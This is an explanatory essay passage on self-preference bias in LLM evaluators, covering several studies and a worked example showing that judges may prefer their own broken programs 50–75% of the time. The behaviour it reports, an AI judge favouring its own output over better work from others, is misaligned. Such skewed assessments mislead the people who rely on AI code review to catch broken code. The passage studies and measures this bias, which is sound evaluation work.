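Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describe self-preference as a judge scoring its own output higher than output that people consider equally good. Queen and Zou found that three effects had grown stronger, including self-preference. They also found that models' preference for AI-written abstracts had reversed, so judges don't seem to have simply developed a general preference for machine-written text.

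A model that usually picks its own answer when judging may be biased, or its answer may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) checks for bias by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted score for the same answer. For code, tests provide a firmer standard because they can show which of two programs works.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used this approach on mathematics, factual questions and short Python programs. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Strong models chose their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly justified. When two of the largest models chose their own answers on the programming and factual tasks, those answers were correct 81–89% of the time. But when a large model's own program was wrong and the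 other was right, the model still preferred its own roughly 50–75% of the time.

A model that judges code can be right most of the time when it prefers its own program and still usually prefer its own program when that program is broken. Suppose a judge compares its own program with another in 100 pairs, exactly one program in each pair works, and the judge wrote the working one in 80. It picks its own program in 78 of those 80 pairs and in 12 of the other 20. Its preference for its own work is then right in 78 of 90 cases, or 87%, yet it prefers its own broken program 60% of the time. The 60% matters more in code review, because a reviewer's job is to catch broken programs.

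Even the 60% is not entirely due to bias. Models tend to fail on hard problems, which are also hard to judge, so a model may choose wrongly without favouring itself. A fair control would replace its broken program with a broken one from another model and see whether the judge still chooses it. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for wrong answers, which would fit either explanation. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would work just as well on current models.

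An older test on code found little self-preference. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged whether functions were correct. Only GPT-4 Turbo overrated its own code compared with other models' code to a statistically significant degree, and the effect was negligible in size. All eight underrated human-written functions, but this isn't good evidence of a bias against human code. Those functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, so nearly all were probably correct, and almost any mistake in judging them would lower their ratings.

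The experiment with Claude and GPT-5.5, in which each model reviewed its own drafts and the other's, offers a hint about newer models. Together, the models broke 9 of 189 working drafts of their own and 18 of 189 written by the other model. They also fixed fewer of their own failing drafts, 24 of 43 compared with 29 of 43 for the other model's. Both differences are consistent with models being more likely to leave their own code alone, but they are small enough to be chance. Having both models review the same drafts again, after a tool has rewritten them in a neutral style, would show whether style is the reason.
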